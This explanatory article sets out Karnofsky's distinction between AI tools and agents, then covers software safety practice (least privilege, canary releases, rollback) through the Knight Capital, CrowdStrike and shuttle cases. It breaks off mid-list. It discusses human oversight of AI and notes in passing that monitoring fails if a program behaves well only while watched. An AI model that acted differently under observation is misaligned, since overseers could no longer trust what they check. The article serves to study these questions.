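# Tools, Agents and the Engineering of Safe Software

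## What is the difference between a tool and an agent in software?

In writing about the safety of artificial intelligence, a *tool* is a program that works out an answer or a plan and reports it, leaving every action to a person. An *agent* works out what to do and then does it. For example, an email program that drafts a reply and shows it on the screen is a tool, but it would be an agent if it also sent the reply itself. The two versions may share nearly all their code but differ in *authority*, the set of actions a program can carry out without a person's decision.

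The distinction in this form comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than humans. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. He had developed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work, in a phone call and emails that they published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). LessWrong, the forum that carried the 2012 essay, credits Karnofsky with the term "tool AI".

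The argument uses some ordinary software terms. *Source code* is the text of instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. An *algorithm*, as Tallinn defined it in the emails, is a sequence of instructions that transform input into output. He allowed the output to be either data or actions, which is roughly the distinction between a tool and an agent. A *specification* states what a program must and must not do, so that people can check the program against it. *Reliability* means that the program consistently does what its specification requires. *Safety* means that it does not lead to harm. A route planner whose specification leaves out the height of bridges can repeatedly send lorries towards a bridge too low for them without malfunctioning, so it is reliable but unsafe. A planner that crashes every morning before it shows anything is unreliable, but it usually does no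 harm.

Karnofsky reasoned about source code in which a programmer can point to the line where calculating stops and acting begins. The AI products that companies now sell as agents are instead built around *learned systems*, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions people wrote.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of "agent" in those products and compares two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The word "tool" in Anthropic's definition can mislead, because the industry now uses it to mean a function that an AI model can call, such as a web browser or a calculator. Such a tool can be what lets a program act, which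 is close to the opposite of what Karnofsky meant by the word.

### Why assuming agents looked more dangerous

Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's argument as follows. Someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and it will act to get the highest score it can. People will not be able to stop it. The rule must therefore be "Friendly", meaning reasonably consistent with what humans want, before anyone switches the machine on.

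Karnofsky supposed that the institute succeeds in building its AGI, writing a formal argument that the utility function is Friendly, and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, though he admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when no feedback corrects them. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, the values it captured might be wrong, or the AGI's model of the world might contain a flaw that stayed hidden until the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to be mistaken, despite decades of work on how to write them.

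He argues that ordinary software development avoids this kind of bet because it mostly produces tools. Someone runs the program, sees that the output is wrong, changes the program and runs it again. The mistakes do little harm because nothing has acted on them. An AGI in "tool mode" could go through the same cycle, and its users could even test a utility function on it before putting that function into an agent. Developers who assume from the start that an AGI must be an agent give up this cycle. That is why he called the institute's path "a more dangerous approach to AI than the traditional approach to software development".

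He thought a tool could still be dangerous. He had told Tallinn that a sufficiently good predictor would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about the program itself. He based his generalisation about software on the applications he knew, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that plenty of software, such as high-frequency trading programs, acts without a person approving each action.

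### Calculate and summarise, calculate and execute

The essay describes a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first use an existing data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.

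Karnofsky stressed that the shared step is an instruction to calculate which action would maximise P, not an order to maximise it. Take a program that calculates the fastest way to the airport. If the traveller looks at the route and stays at home, the program has still completed all its instructions. He therefore thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something, and he saw no reason to expect deceit in its summary, because its instructions contain no purpose that deceit would serve.

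He was less sure that every intelligent program can be split this way. His intuition was that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, so a programmer could keep those steps and leave out the execution. But he said he was not highly confident of this, and he accepted that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might not allow a tool mode.

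### The "Google Maps AGI", line by line

Karnofsky's first sketch for Tallinn had two lines. The first used the data to predict the result of a hypothetical action, and the second printed the prediction. On 18 May 2011 he sent a fuller version, which he called the Google Maps AGI, in pseudocode, a notation that looks like a program but is meant for human readers. Words that begin with a dollar sign are variables, which are named values the program stores.

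1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());`
   The program reads the user's request and builds a scoring rule from it. For a journey the rule might be "early arrival is good, tolls are bad". Karnofsky assumed that this function would understand a speaker about as well as a person does.

2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {`
   This opens a loop. The program will go through a list of possible actions one at a time, and the list does not change while it runs.

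3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);`
   For each action, the program estimates what would happen if someone took it. No one takes it at this point. The data are fixed too, though there are more of them than any human could process. Karnofsky thought that this function alone had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human way of predicting, run on much better hardware.

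4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);`
   The scoring rule from the opening line turns the predicted outcome into a number.

5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)`
   When the number beats the best so far, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it. Then the loop moves on to the next action.

6. `report($leading_action);`
   With the list finished, the program shows the winner. Karnofsky had in mind a display like that of Google Maps, which would break the action into parts and give predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

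Only the last line reaches anything outside the program. Changing `report` to `execute` there turns the tool into an agent without any other change. Tallinn pointed out that a programmer could also do this without editing the tool, by writing a short "master" program that repeatedly requests the best next action from the tool and carries it out. He asked whether Karnofsky agreed that this extension was rather trivial, and Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". The same predictor can therefore be part of a tool or an agent, and someone who inspected only the predictor could not tell which.

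The sketch's loop stores only the leading action, so, read literally, its final line has no runners-up to show, although the essay calls for them. Critics raised larger concerns. Tallinn worried about `prediction_function`, and Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought that writing a trustworthy summary was nearly the entire problem.

### How a tool differs from an oracle

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, whatever its internal goals. That sounds like a tool, and in 2011 Karnofsky described his Google Maps AGI as "a form of Oracle". Tallinn had just given him a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Bostrom classifies systems by what they do for people, so a program that only reports information is an oracle.

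By 2012 Karnofsky was distinguishing tools from agents by their internal workings. He had encountered two descriptions of an oracle. In one, an AI with harmful goals is confined to a sealed box while humans try to force useful answers out of it. In the other, designers give the AI a utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully, and he thought such a function would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. He thought neither described a tool, which on his account has no driving utility function and nothing that needs to be confined.

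Two imaginary route planners with identical screens illustrate the difference. One shows the route with the shortest travel time. The other chooses whichever display is most likely to bring the driver past a sponsor's petrol station. Neither controls the car, so both are oracles in the broad sense, but only the second chooses what to display for its effect on the driver. A participant in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, drew the same distinction, saying that a tool keeps the search for the best answer separate from the choice of how to present it.

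### Five conditions for a tool

Karnofsky never drew up a checklist. The five tool conditions below are this reference's summary of his text, and the numbering is not his.

1. Calculating and executing are separate steps in the code.
2. The data are fixed, or the program gathers more only through a few actions that people have judged safe in advance.
3. The report shows likely outcomes and alternatives in a form that people understand.
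4. Nothing happens unless a person decides it.
5. People drop a review step only after it has been shown to work as intended.

The condition on data answers an objection he had heard, that a program might do something dangerous to improve its predictions. He replied that the tool works with the data it has. If more data would help, its report can say so and suggest how to get them. He allowed a small exception for simple, pre-approved requests, such as a query to one of Google's services. The same exception must also apply to the rule that nothing happens without a person's decision. That rule is otherwise strict and covers the program's own source code. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* observed that a tool could recommend a rewrite of itself, but humans would have to put the new version in place.

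The condition on review steps concerns a program's history, whereas an engineer can check the other four by examining the program and how people use it. Karnofsky wrote the relevant passage only about data collection. He said that, over time, people might let the AI skip particular reviews of its proposals once it was clear that things worked as intended. The emails support a wider reading, since he said there that people do not connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe. A program that repeatedly meets this condition will gradually stop being a tool. The condition therefore offers a way to arrive at an agent by experiment, which is what Karnofsky hoped for.

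### One route planner, three products

Google Maps was Karnofsky's own example, and a route planner can be taken further than he took it. Yudkowsky noted that a real planner does not try every route, as the pseudocode would, and named a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star"). The planner treats the map as a network of junctions joined by roads, each road with a travel time. For a junction *n*, let *g(n)* be the time needed to reach it from the start and *h(n)* an estimate of the time still to go. The planner keeps extending its search from the junction with the smallest total,

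*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*,

until it reaches the destination. If *h* never overestimates, the route it finds is the quickest on the map. Programmers in a hurry multiply *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1, which usually speeds up the search and still guarantees a route no more than *w* times as long as the quickest. Suppose a company sells this one algorithm in three products.

In the first product, the program draws a map. The driver asks for the quickest way home, sees a blue line and two grey alternatives with their arrival times, and picks one or ignores them all. The program gets live traffic figures through preset queries. All five conditions hold. The program does replace some human work, and it fits the definition of automation that *Automation* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2003) uses, in which a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a human used to carry out.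 But the function here is planning, and the program has authority only to display routes.

The second product is a navigator that, when it finds a faster road, announces the change, waits ten seconds, and switches unless the driver presses "cancel". Because silence counts as consent, the route can now change without anyone deciding that it should. The report is also shorter, just a sentence spoken to someone who is busy driving. The program has gained some authority, but only a little, because the driver still turns the wheel. Whether the company dropped the confirmation button properly depends on whether it first watched thousands of drivers accept good changes and refuse bad ones, or just found the button annoying.

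In the third product, the route goes straight to software that steers and brakes. The passenger now says "take me home" instead of asking "what is the quickest way home?", and decides nothing along the way. The condition on data no longer holds either, because the car learns what is round the corner by driving round it, and driving is hardly a simple action that someone judged safe in advance. The code may still keep planning and steering apart, which helps the engineers who test the car but gives the passenger no chance to say no. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Robotaxi companies have since built businesses on cars that drive their own routes.

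| | Map display | Rerouting navigator | Driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate steps in the code | holds | holds | can hold |
| 2. Fixed data or safe gathering | holds | holds | fails |
| 3. Report people can use | holds | partly fails | fails for the single turns |
| 4. A person decides | holds | fails for the route, holds for the wheel | fails after the destination is set |
| 5. Review dropped only once proven | nothing dropped | depends on the company's record | depends on the company's record |
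| Authority | draw on a screen | change the route | steer, brake, accelerate |
| Planning algorithm | A* | A* | A* |

If the map still shows a bridge that the city demolished last month, all three products calculate the same impossible route. The person using the map display may well know that the bridge is gone and can choose another route. The driver with the navigator has ten seconds to object to the change, and after that has to notice the missing bridge through the windscreen. In the self-driving car, safety depends on whether the engineers built another check that stops it at the barrier. The planner is equally unreliable in each case, but the possible harm grows with the authority people give it.

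Engineers have long graded this kind of growth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment to the standard levels for driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the idea to learned systems. They hold the AI model, its software and its surroundings constant and change only the role of the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. At the operator level, the AI suggests search terms while the user plans and does the work, which is close to Karnofsky's tool even though the framework calls it an agent. At the observer level, the user can only watch. They conclude that developers choose how autonomous a system is separately from how capable it is.

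Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unattended all day. Another program may be able to browse, write files and run code but have little autonomy because it stops for approval at each step. Authority, as defined above, depends on both agency and autonomy, so both programs have little of it. A program has a lot of authority when it can do a great deal without approval.

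People who automate routine work tend to move gradually from tools to agents. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said the usual path is to write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this without causing damage only through long experience and many errors, and still got surprises.

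## How do people stay in control of ordinary software?

Karnofsky bases his case for tools partly on the claim that "practically all software developed to date can (and usually does) run as a tool" (reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). If so, people already control software mainly by reading its suggestions and deciding what to do with them, and they would control a tool-AGI the same way.

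In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky listed high-frequency trading among several counterexamples in which software acts without waiting for a person's approval. A computer reallocates its memory without asking the user. A car's software adjusts the fuel mix and applies stability control, which helps the driver out of a skid, without suggesting either first. Factory robots move by themselves. People notice the software that has a screen, but Yudkowsky argued that it is a small and unrepresentative part of all software.

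He was right about how software usually runs. While a phone shows its owner three possible routes home, its operating system makes thousands of small decisions about memory and battery power that no one sees. It is less clear whether software *can* run as a tool. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which could just as well display its best answers and their scores without speaking any of them. An engineer could rewrite stability control in the same way, so that the dashboard recommended braking the front left wheel, but the car would leave the road before the driver had read the message. Yudkowsky saw a general trade-off, in which programmers leave people out because human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. Karnofsky's picture fits infrequent decisions that can be made slowly, such as which way to drive home, where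 the person may have information the program lacks.

The counterexamples don't refute Karnofsky's more modest point that people let software act only once they are very confident it is safe. Stability control fits that rule because its engineers need to be sure of it before anyone buys the car. People control most software this way, by checking the program before it runs and limiting what it can do, and they seldom approve its actions one by one.

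Large companies often don't approve new versions one by one either. *Conveyor*, by Grubic, Wang and colleagues, describes how Meta manages over 30,000 pipelines, the automated routes by which new code reaches its machines. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers (a standard way to package a program with everything it needs), 97% release new versions with no manual step, and 55% release every change as soon as it passes automated tests. The ride-hailing company Lyft reported at the software conference QCon that it releases new versions of more than 90% of its 1,000 or so services automatically. Lyft says this improved reliability, because the old manual procedure had led to large, delayed batches of changes.

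People intervene when something looks wrong. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that a program that receives suspicious new data keep running on its old settings until a human approves the new ones.

### Writing and checking a change

To see how the checking works, suppose an online shop has a payment service that sends each order to the customer's bank. Sometimes the bank doesn't respond, the customer sees an error message, and the shop loses the sale. The sales manager wants the service to try again.

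Engineers concentrate on changes because they cause so much of the trouble. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists what triggered the company's outages from 2010 to 2017, based on thousands of internal reports. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, new configuration (the settings that programs read) triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%. These are one company's figures, and a trigger is not the whole cause, but they explain why a team might spend a week on a twenty-line change.

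The team begins with a specification. If the bank has not answered within five seconds, the service must send the payment once more. It must never charge a customer twice for the same order. The second requirement is much harder to check than the first. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on computer security that engineers still use. They pointed out that to prove something never happens, one has to show that one has anticipated every way it could. In the shop's case, the danger is that the bank takes the money but its answer gets lost on the way back, so the service sends the payment again. Writing the specification keeps the team from building the wrong thing, but only as far as people can say beforehand what they want.

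A programmer then writes the change, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code, a step called *code review*. The colleague notices that the second attempt carries a new payment number. A bank that had already processed the first attempt would treat the second as another purchase, so the programmer changes the code to give both attempts the same number. Review catches mistakes that the programmer didn't think to test for, but it depends on people being able to read a line of code and work out what the machine will do. It also depends on a change to one part of the program leaving the other parts alone. The colleague read only the lines about repeated payments, trusting that they would not alter how the shop calculates tax.

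Engineers then use automated tests, which are small programs that run the service and compare the result with the right answer. One test simulates a bank that takes the money but sends no reply, then counts the charges. Engineers also rerun thousands of older tests in case the change has broken something that used to work. A passed test is good evidence if the program is repeatable, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, but weaker evidence if the test doesn't resemble real use. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases new versions, warns that test environments never quite match the real one and that tests probably miss some situations. Payments are even harder to test, because artificial traffic sent to a billing system might reach the card companies, which would then charge real customers. Engineers can avoid this risk by excluding the dangerous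 parts, but those parts then go untested.

A *version control* system stores each version of the code, with its author and date. It prevents confusion about which version is running and lets the team find the change that introduced a fault. Google's engineers expect last week's source code, built again today, to produce the same program. All this relies on the stored code determining what the program does. If behaviour also depends on a setting or leftover file outside the stored code, the team can restore the old code and still get the new behaviour.

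### Limiting what the program can reach

Checking never finds every mistake, so engineers also restrict what a faulty program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known rule is *least privilege*, which gives every program and user only the access that the job requires. Their first reason was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The shop's payment service can read the order it is processing and send charges and refunds to the bank. It cannot open the payroll or change prices, even if it has a bug.

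Saltzer and Schroeder also advised that a system should allow nothing by default and list what is permitted. If someone leaves a necessary permission off that list, the program is refused and the team quickly finds out. If the system instead allows everything except a list of prohibitions, a missing entry permits something that should be forbidden, and no one may notice in normal use. For the most serious actions, they recommended requiring two separate keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough. The shop might require a manager to confirm each refund above £1,000, reserving individual approval for the few cases that justify the delay.

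*Isolation* enforces such limits while the program runs. In the simple form that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the computer stores two numbers for each program, which record where its memory starts and how far it extends. The hardware checks every memory access against these numbers and blocks any outside that range. Only a supervisor program can change these numbers. A fault in the payment service therefore cannot overwrite the memory of the program that prints delivery labels.

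These limits work even if the program's code is unreadable and its behaviour erratic, because the hardware still blocks forbidden access. But the guard must be correct, and the task must be narrow enough for someone to list what it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that attempts to break into many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs that got at information they weren't supposed to have. They advised keeping the guard small and inspecting it line by line, because ordinary use almost never exposes its flaws. Even when the task is narrow, least privilege cannot stop a program from misusing the access it needs. For example, a payment service must be able to take people's money, so least privilege cannot stop it from taking the money twice.

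### Releasing the change and taking it back

The team now gives the new version to 1% of customers. This is a *staged release*, and engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. The method assumes that the first customers resemble the rest. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Waze made this estimate itself, and Google Cloud, which published it, has release software to promote. Even if the estimate is right, other safeguards are needed for the remaining three quarters of incidents.

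*Monitoring* software counts failures and delays in both versions. Google compares the two over the same hours, because customers behave differently on Mondays than on Sundays. It recommends no more than about a dozen measurements, chosen for how well they reflect what users notice. Monitoring shortens how long a fault does harm, provided that the fault changes one of the chosen measurements and that the program behaves the same when it is monitored. Few engineers state the second condition, because ordinary software already meets it. The payment service runs the same instructions whether or not someone is counting its errors. A dishonest programmer could write a version that behaved well during its first week and badly afterwards, but a reviewer could find the code responsible.

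If the new version does worse, the release software returns everyone to the old one. This *rollback* stops further harm even if nobody yet understands the fault, and it is easier when each release contains only a small change. Rollback does not undo what the program has already done, so it is a full remedy only where those effects are reversible. The shop can refund a double charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

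The team has also put the retry behind an *off switch*, a setting that turns one feature on or off. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends these switches because operators can disable a faulty feature and keep the rest of the release. A switch saves time in an emergency, but it works only if the rest of the program can run without the feature and nothing in the program interferes with the switch. Turning off the whole payment service is a harder decision because the shop then can't sell anything.

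After a serious fault, the team writes an *incident review* that explains what happened, why the safeguards missed it and what should change. O'Reilly's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's handbook on reliability, says that writing one is not a punishment. A good review prevents the same kind of fault from returning. To achieve this, engineers must be able to reproduce the fault from the records and repair it without affecting other parts of the software, so they again need repeatable behaviour and local changes.

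### What a staged release can detect

Suppose that the new version fails on 1 request in 10,000, at random, and that the first stage receives 10,000 requests an hour. A single request goes well with probability 1 − 1/10,000. For *n* requests all to go well, that has to happen *n* times in a row. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*,

which is very close to *1 − e^(−n/10,000)*, where *e* is about 2.718. After one hour *n* is 10,000 and *P* is 63%. After two hours it is 86%, and after three hours 95%. In general, a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing a fault needs about 3/*p* requests, where *p* is the fault's probability per request.

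If the whole service handles a million requests an hour, the first stage, with 1% of the traffic, handles 10,000. About three payments will fail during three hours at that stage. If everyone had received the new version at once, about 300 would have failed in the same time.

A failure does not necessarily reveal a new fault, because the old version sometimes fails too. If the old version fails on 1 request in 1,000, the first stage produces about ten failures an hour from old causes and one from the new fault. Over *t* hours, the old causes produce about 10*t* failures, with a typical random variation of √(10*t*), and the new fault adds *t*. This addition reaches three times the typical variation when *t* = 90. A fault that would have appeared within hours on a service with no other failures therefore takes nearly four days to stand out on this one.

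The first stage is unlikely to catch rarer faults. If the new version fails on 1 request in 10 million, the company has a 0.3% chance of seeing the fault in three hours of the first stage. A 95% chance would take 3,000 hours, or about four months, and few companies will wait that long. Once everyone has the new version, the fault will occur every ten hours on average, so the company will discover it from the harm it does. That may be acceptable for a double charge, since someone can apologise and return the money.

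Some faults happen often but leave no trace in the measurements. Monitoring software, for example, may record a double charge as two successful payments. Suppose the fault again affects 1 request in 10,000, but only one affected customer in a hundred complains and reaches the right team. The visible rate is then one in a million, and the team needs 300 hours instead of three. If nobody complains, the fault can go unnoticed for years. Faults also may not occur at random. Google notes that performance problems typically show up only under heavy load, so a trial at night may run perfectly just because traffic is light.

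Canary releases are a poor protection against irreversible harm because they have to let a fault happen in order to detect it. Google's calculation treats failed requests as a budget, of which a canary uses a small part, but a footnote says this excludes incidents such as data leaks. If one faulty request can publish every customer's card number, it does the same damage during a 1% trial as after a full release. A smaller first stage makes such a request less likely in any given hour but doesn't reduce the damage if one occurs.

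### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to buy and sell so many unwanted shares in about 45 minutes that it lost over $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

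The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, since no one was using it. After that change, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if switched on.

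In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its old activation setting. From 27 July technicians copied the new code onto the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the copying, and no one noticed the omission. The installation was gradual, like a staged release, but the early stages presumably had none of the orders that would have revealed the problem, because the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August.

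When trading opened that day, seven servers worked properly, but the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

The trades came at an average of nearly 1,500 a second, so no person could have approved them individually. Knight needed an automatic limit at the point where orders left the firm. The SEC found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't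 display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Between 8:01 and the opening of the market at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Rollback then made things worse. While the router was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That left the old code in place, and incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The old code had been harmless only because nobody was sending it that setting, so restoring it was safe only if everything around it had stayed the same.

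The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an incident in October 2011, when the firm accidentally traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

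### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and computers around the world began to crash and restart in a loop. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines were affected, under 1% of the total, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at organisations including hospitals and airlines.

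CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for one type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The twelve automated test cases also used the wildcard. One of the new rules was the first to require a particular value in field 21. The program that checked rules before release passed it because that program worked from the definition with 21 fields. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

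A simple check that the list was long enough, or one test with a real value in the last field, would have prevented the crash. A staged release would still have kept the damage small, but CrowdStrike did not release its detection rules in stages. It extensively tested each new version of the sensor program, including through Microsoft's certification. The rules were configuration data, and the company had designed them to reach customers quickly because attacks continue while a trial runs. Google's outage figures suggest that configuration needs nearly as much caution as code.

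This fault was common and easy to notice. A computer that had received the file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs. Even if only half of the machines would have crashed within an hour, a first stage of ten would have exposed the fault in that time with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

The sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which made a small error much more damaging. The operating system can shut down an isolated program that reads memory outside its share and carry on, but the same error in the kernel stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike defends this design, saying that a security product needs kernel access to see and block attacks, and that Windows doesn't yet support a strong product that runs entirely outside the kernel. So least privilege may have allowed this access, since the task arguably required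 it. The access also made recovery harder, because the sensor loads early in start-up and a computer that crashes each time it starts may never download a corrected file. Many machines were working again within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing length check and tests that put a real value in every field. It now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and then to wider groups, waiting at each step and rolling the rules back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules, which CrowdStrike previously decided for them.

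## How is software built when a failure can kill?

An online shop can refund a double charge, so it can accept finding some of its software's faults in use. In 2012 Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute for examples of software whose developers had needed something close to a proof of safety before they ran it. A commenter on LessWrong offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, and thought Karnofsky's cycle of running a program, looking at the result and correcting it was closer to web development, where less is at stake.

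In both examples, the software can contain an error even when its output looks right. A badly encrypted message looks just as scrambled as a well encrypted one, so nobody notices the mistake until the wrong person reads the message. The shuttle's software could work on every flight and still contain an error that mattered only in an emergency. The shuttle's record is unusually detailed, and it only partly supports the commenter's claim.

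### The space shuttle's flight software

The space shuttle's main program throttled the engines, fired the jets that turned the craft, and guided it to landing. It was *safety-critical software*, meaning that its failure could kill or injure people. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how IBM's Federal Systems Division wrote and maintained it for NASA. The program had about 420,000 lines. Another 1.4 million lines built it, tested it and simulated flights, and these had to be just as good, because a faulty simulator can hide a fault in the flight program. About 275 people worked on the software. Four computers on board ran identical copies and compared their results every 3 to 4 milliseconds, so that the system could drop a computer that failed. After IBM delivered a new version, NASA usually spent six to nine months training crews and testing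 the software with the flight hardware before flying it.

When someone found a fault, the team removed it, identified its cause, fixed the part of the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. Knight Capital skipped that last step after its first erroneous trades in October 2011.

In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015), an engineer who helped to verify the program, counts 2,764 errors that the team found before the first flight in April 1981. He estimates that about 55 of them could have destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew. When Challenger broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained over 300 errors that engineers would discover during the next 25 years, or roughly 0.7 per thousand lines if the program was already as long as it was in the 1990s. By the mid-1990s,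 the three latest versions had one known error each, while a commercial program of that size might have had thousands. Such counts leave out any errors that nobody has found.

NASA also flew with errors it knew about. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains that a *waiver* recorded a decision to accept a risk, such as a known software error, rather than delay a flight.

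On 30 September 1981 the crew of the second space shuttle flight were in a simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain, when all four computers froze. Two engines had failed within about a second of each other, so the program re-entered a routine it had not finished, without resetting it, and jumped to an unrelated part of the code. The same fault had been present on the first flight. Having four computers protected the crew if one broke, but not if the program was faulty, because all four ran the same program. A separately written backup program took over after ten seconds.

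Another error came closer to a real accident. The program sent "arm" and "fire" commands to the hardware that released the boosters and the fuel tank, and on the mission STS-41D the timing between the two commands could go wrong. Orr puts the chance of that at 1 in 6. The crew tried to launch on 26 June 1984, but the countdown stopped six seconds before lift-off. IBM raised the timing problem later that summer. NASA then tested the hardware, found that it would not have worked correctly, and delayed the next launch by two days for a software fix. Mike Mullane, one of the astronauts on that mission, praised the programmers in Amazing Stories (2015), noting that no crew in 135 missions had to switch to the backup. Orr lists no flown error this severe that engineers discovered after flights resumed in 1988. For one of the last missions, NASA still put the risk of a catastrophic software error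 during ascent at 1 in 4,400.

So the shuttle's engineers did run their program first and correct it later. Years of runs in laboratories and simulators revealed many of the 2,764 early errors. This is Karnofsky's cycle with the added requirement that the program run where its mistakes hurt nobody and conditions are close enough to real flight to reveal them. Computer time for such testing was scarce. Before the first flight, one of Orr's tests needed 18 hours, and he had three hours each weekend.

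### Hazards and fault trees

Engineers test a program to find out whether it meets its specification, but they also need to know which failures could hurt someone. Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. A *hazard* is a state of a system that, in bad conditions, leads to an accident. For example, a hospital pump may drip a strong painkiller into a patient's vein at a rate that a program calculates from the patient's weight. The hazard is that the pump runs too fast, which can lead to an accident in which the patient stops breathing. This is more likely at night, when nobody is near.

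To find hazards, engineers go through each thing the system does and ask what would happen if it did too much or too little, acted too early or too late, or did nothing. A painkiller pump that runs too slowly leaves the patient in pain, and one that runs too fast can kill. The method is systematic, but engineers can still miss a hazard if nobody thinks to ask the right question.

A *fault tree* then traces one hazard back to its causes. Suppose the pump also has a mechanical limiter that stops the flow if it exceeds a safe rate. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one treatment.

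- A lethal rate reaches the patient if **both** of these happen:
  - the pump has the wrong setting, because **either**
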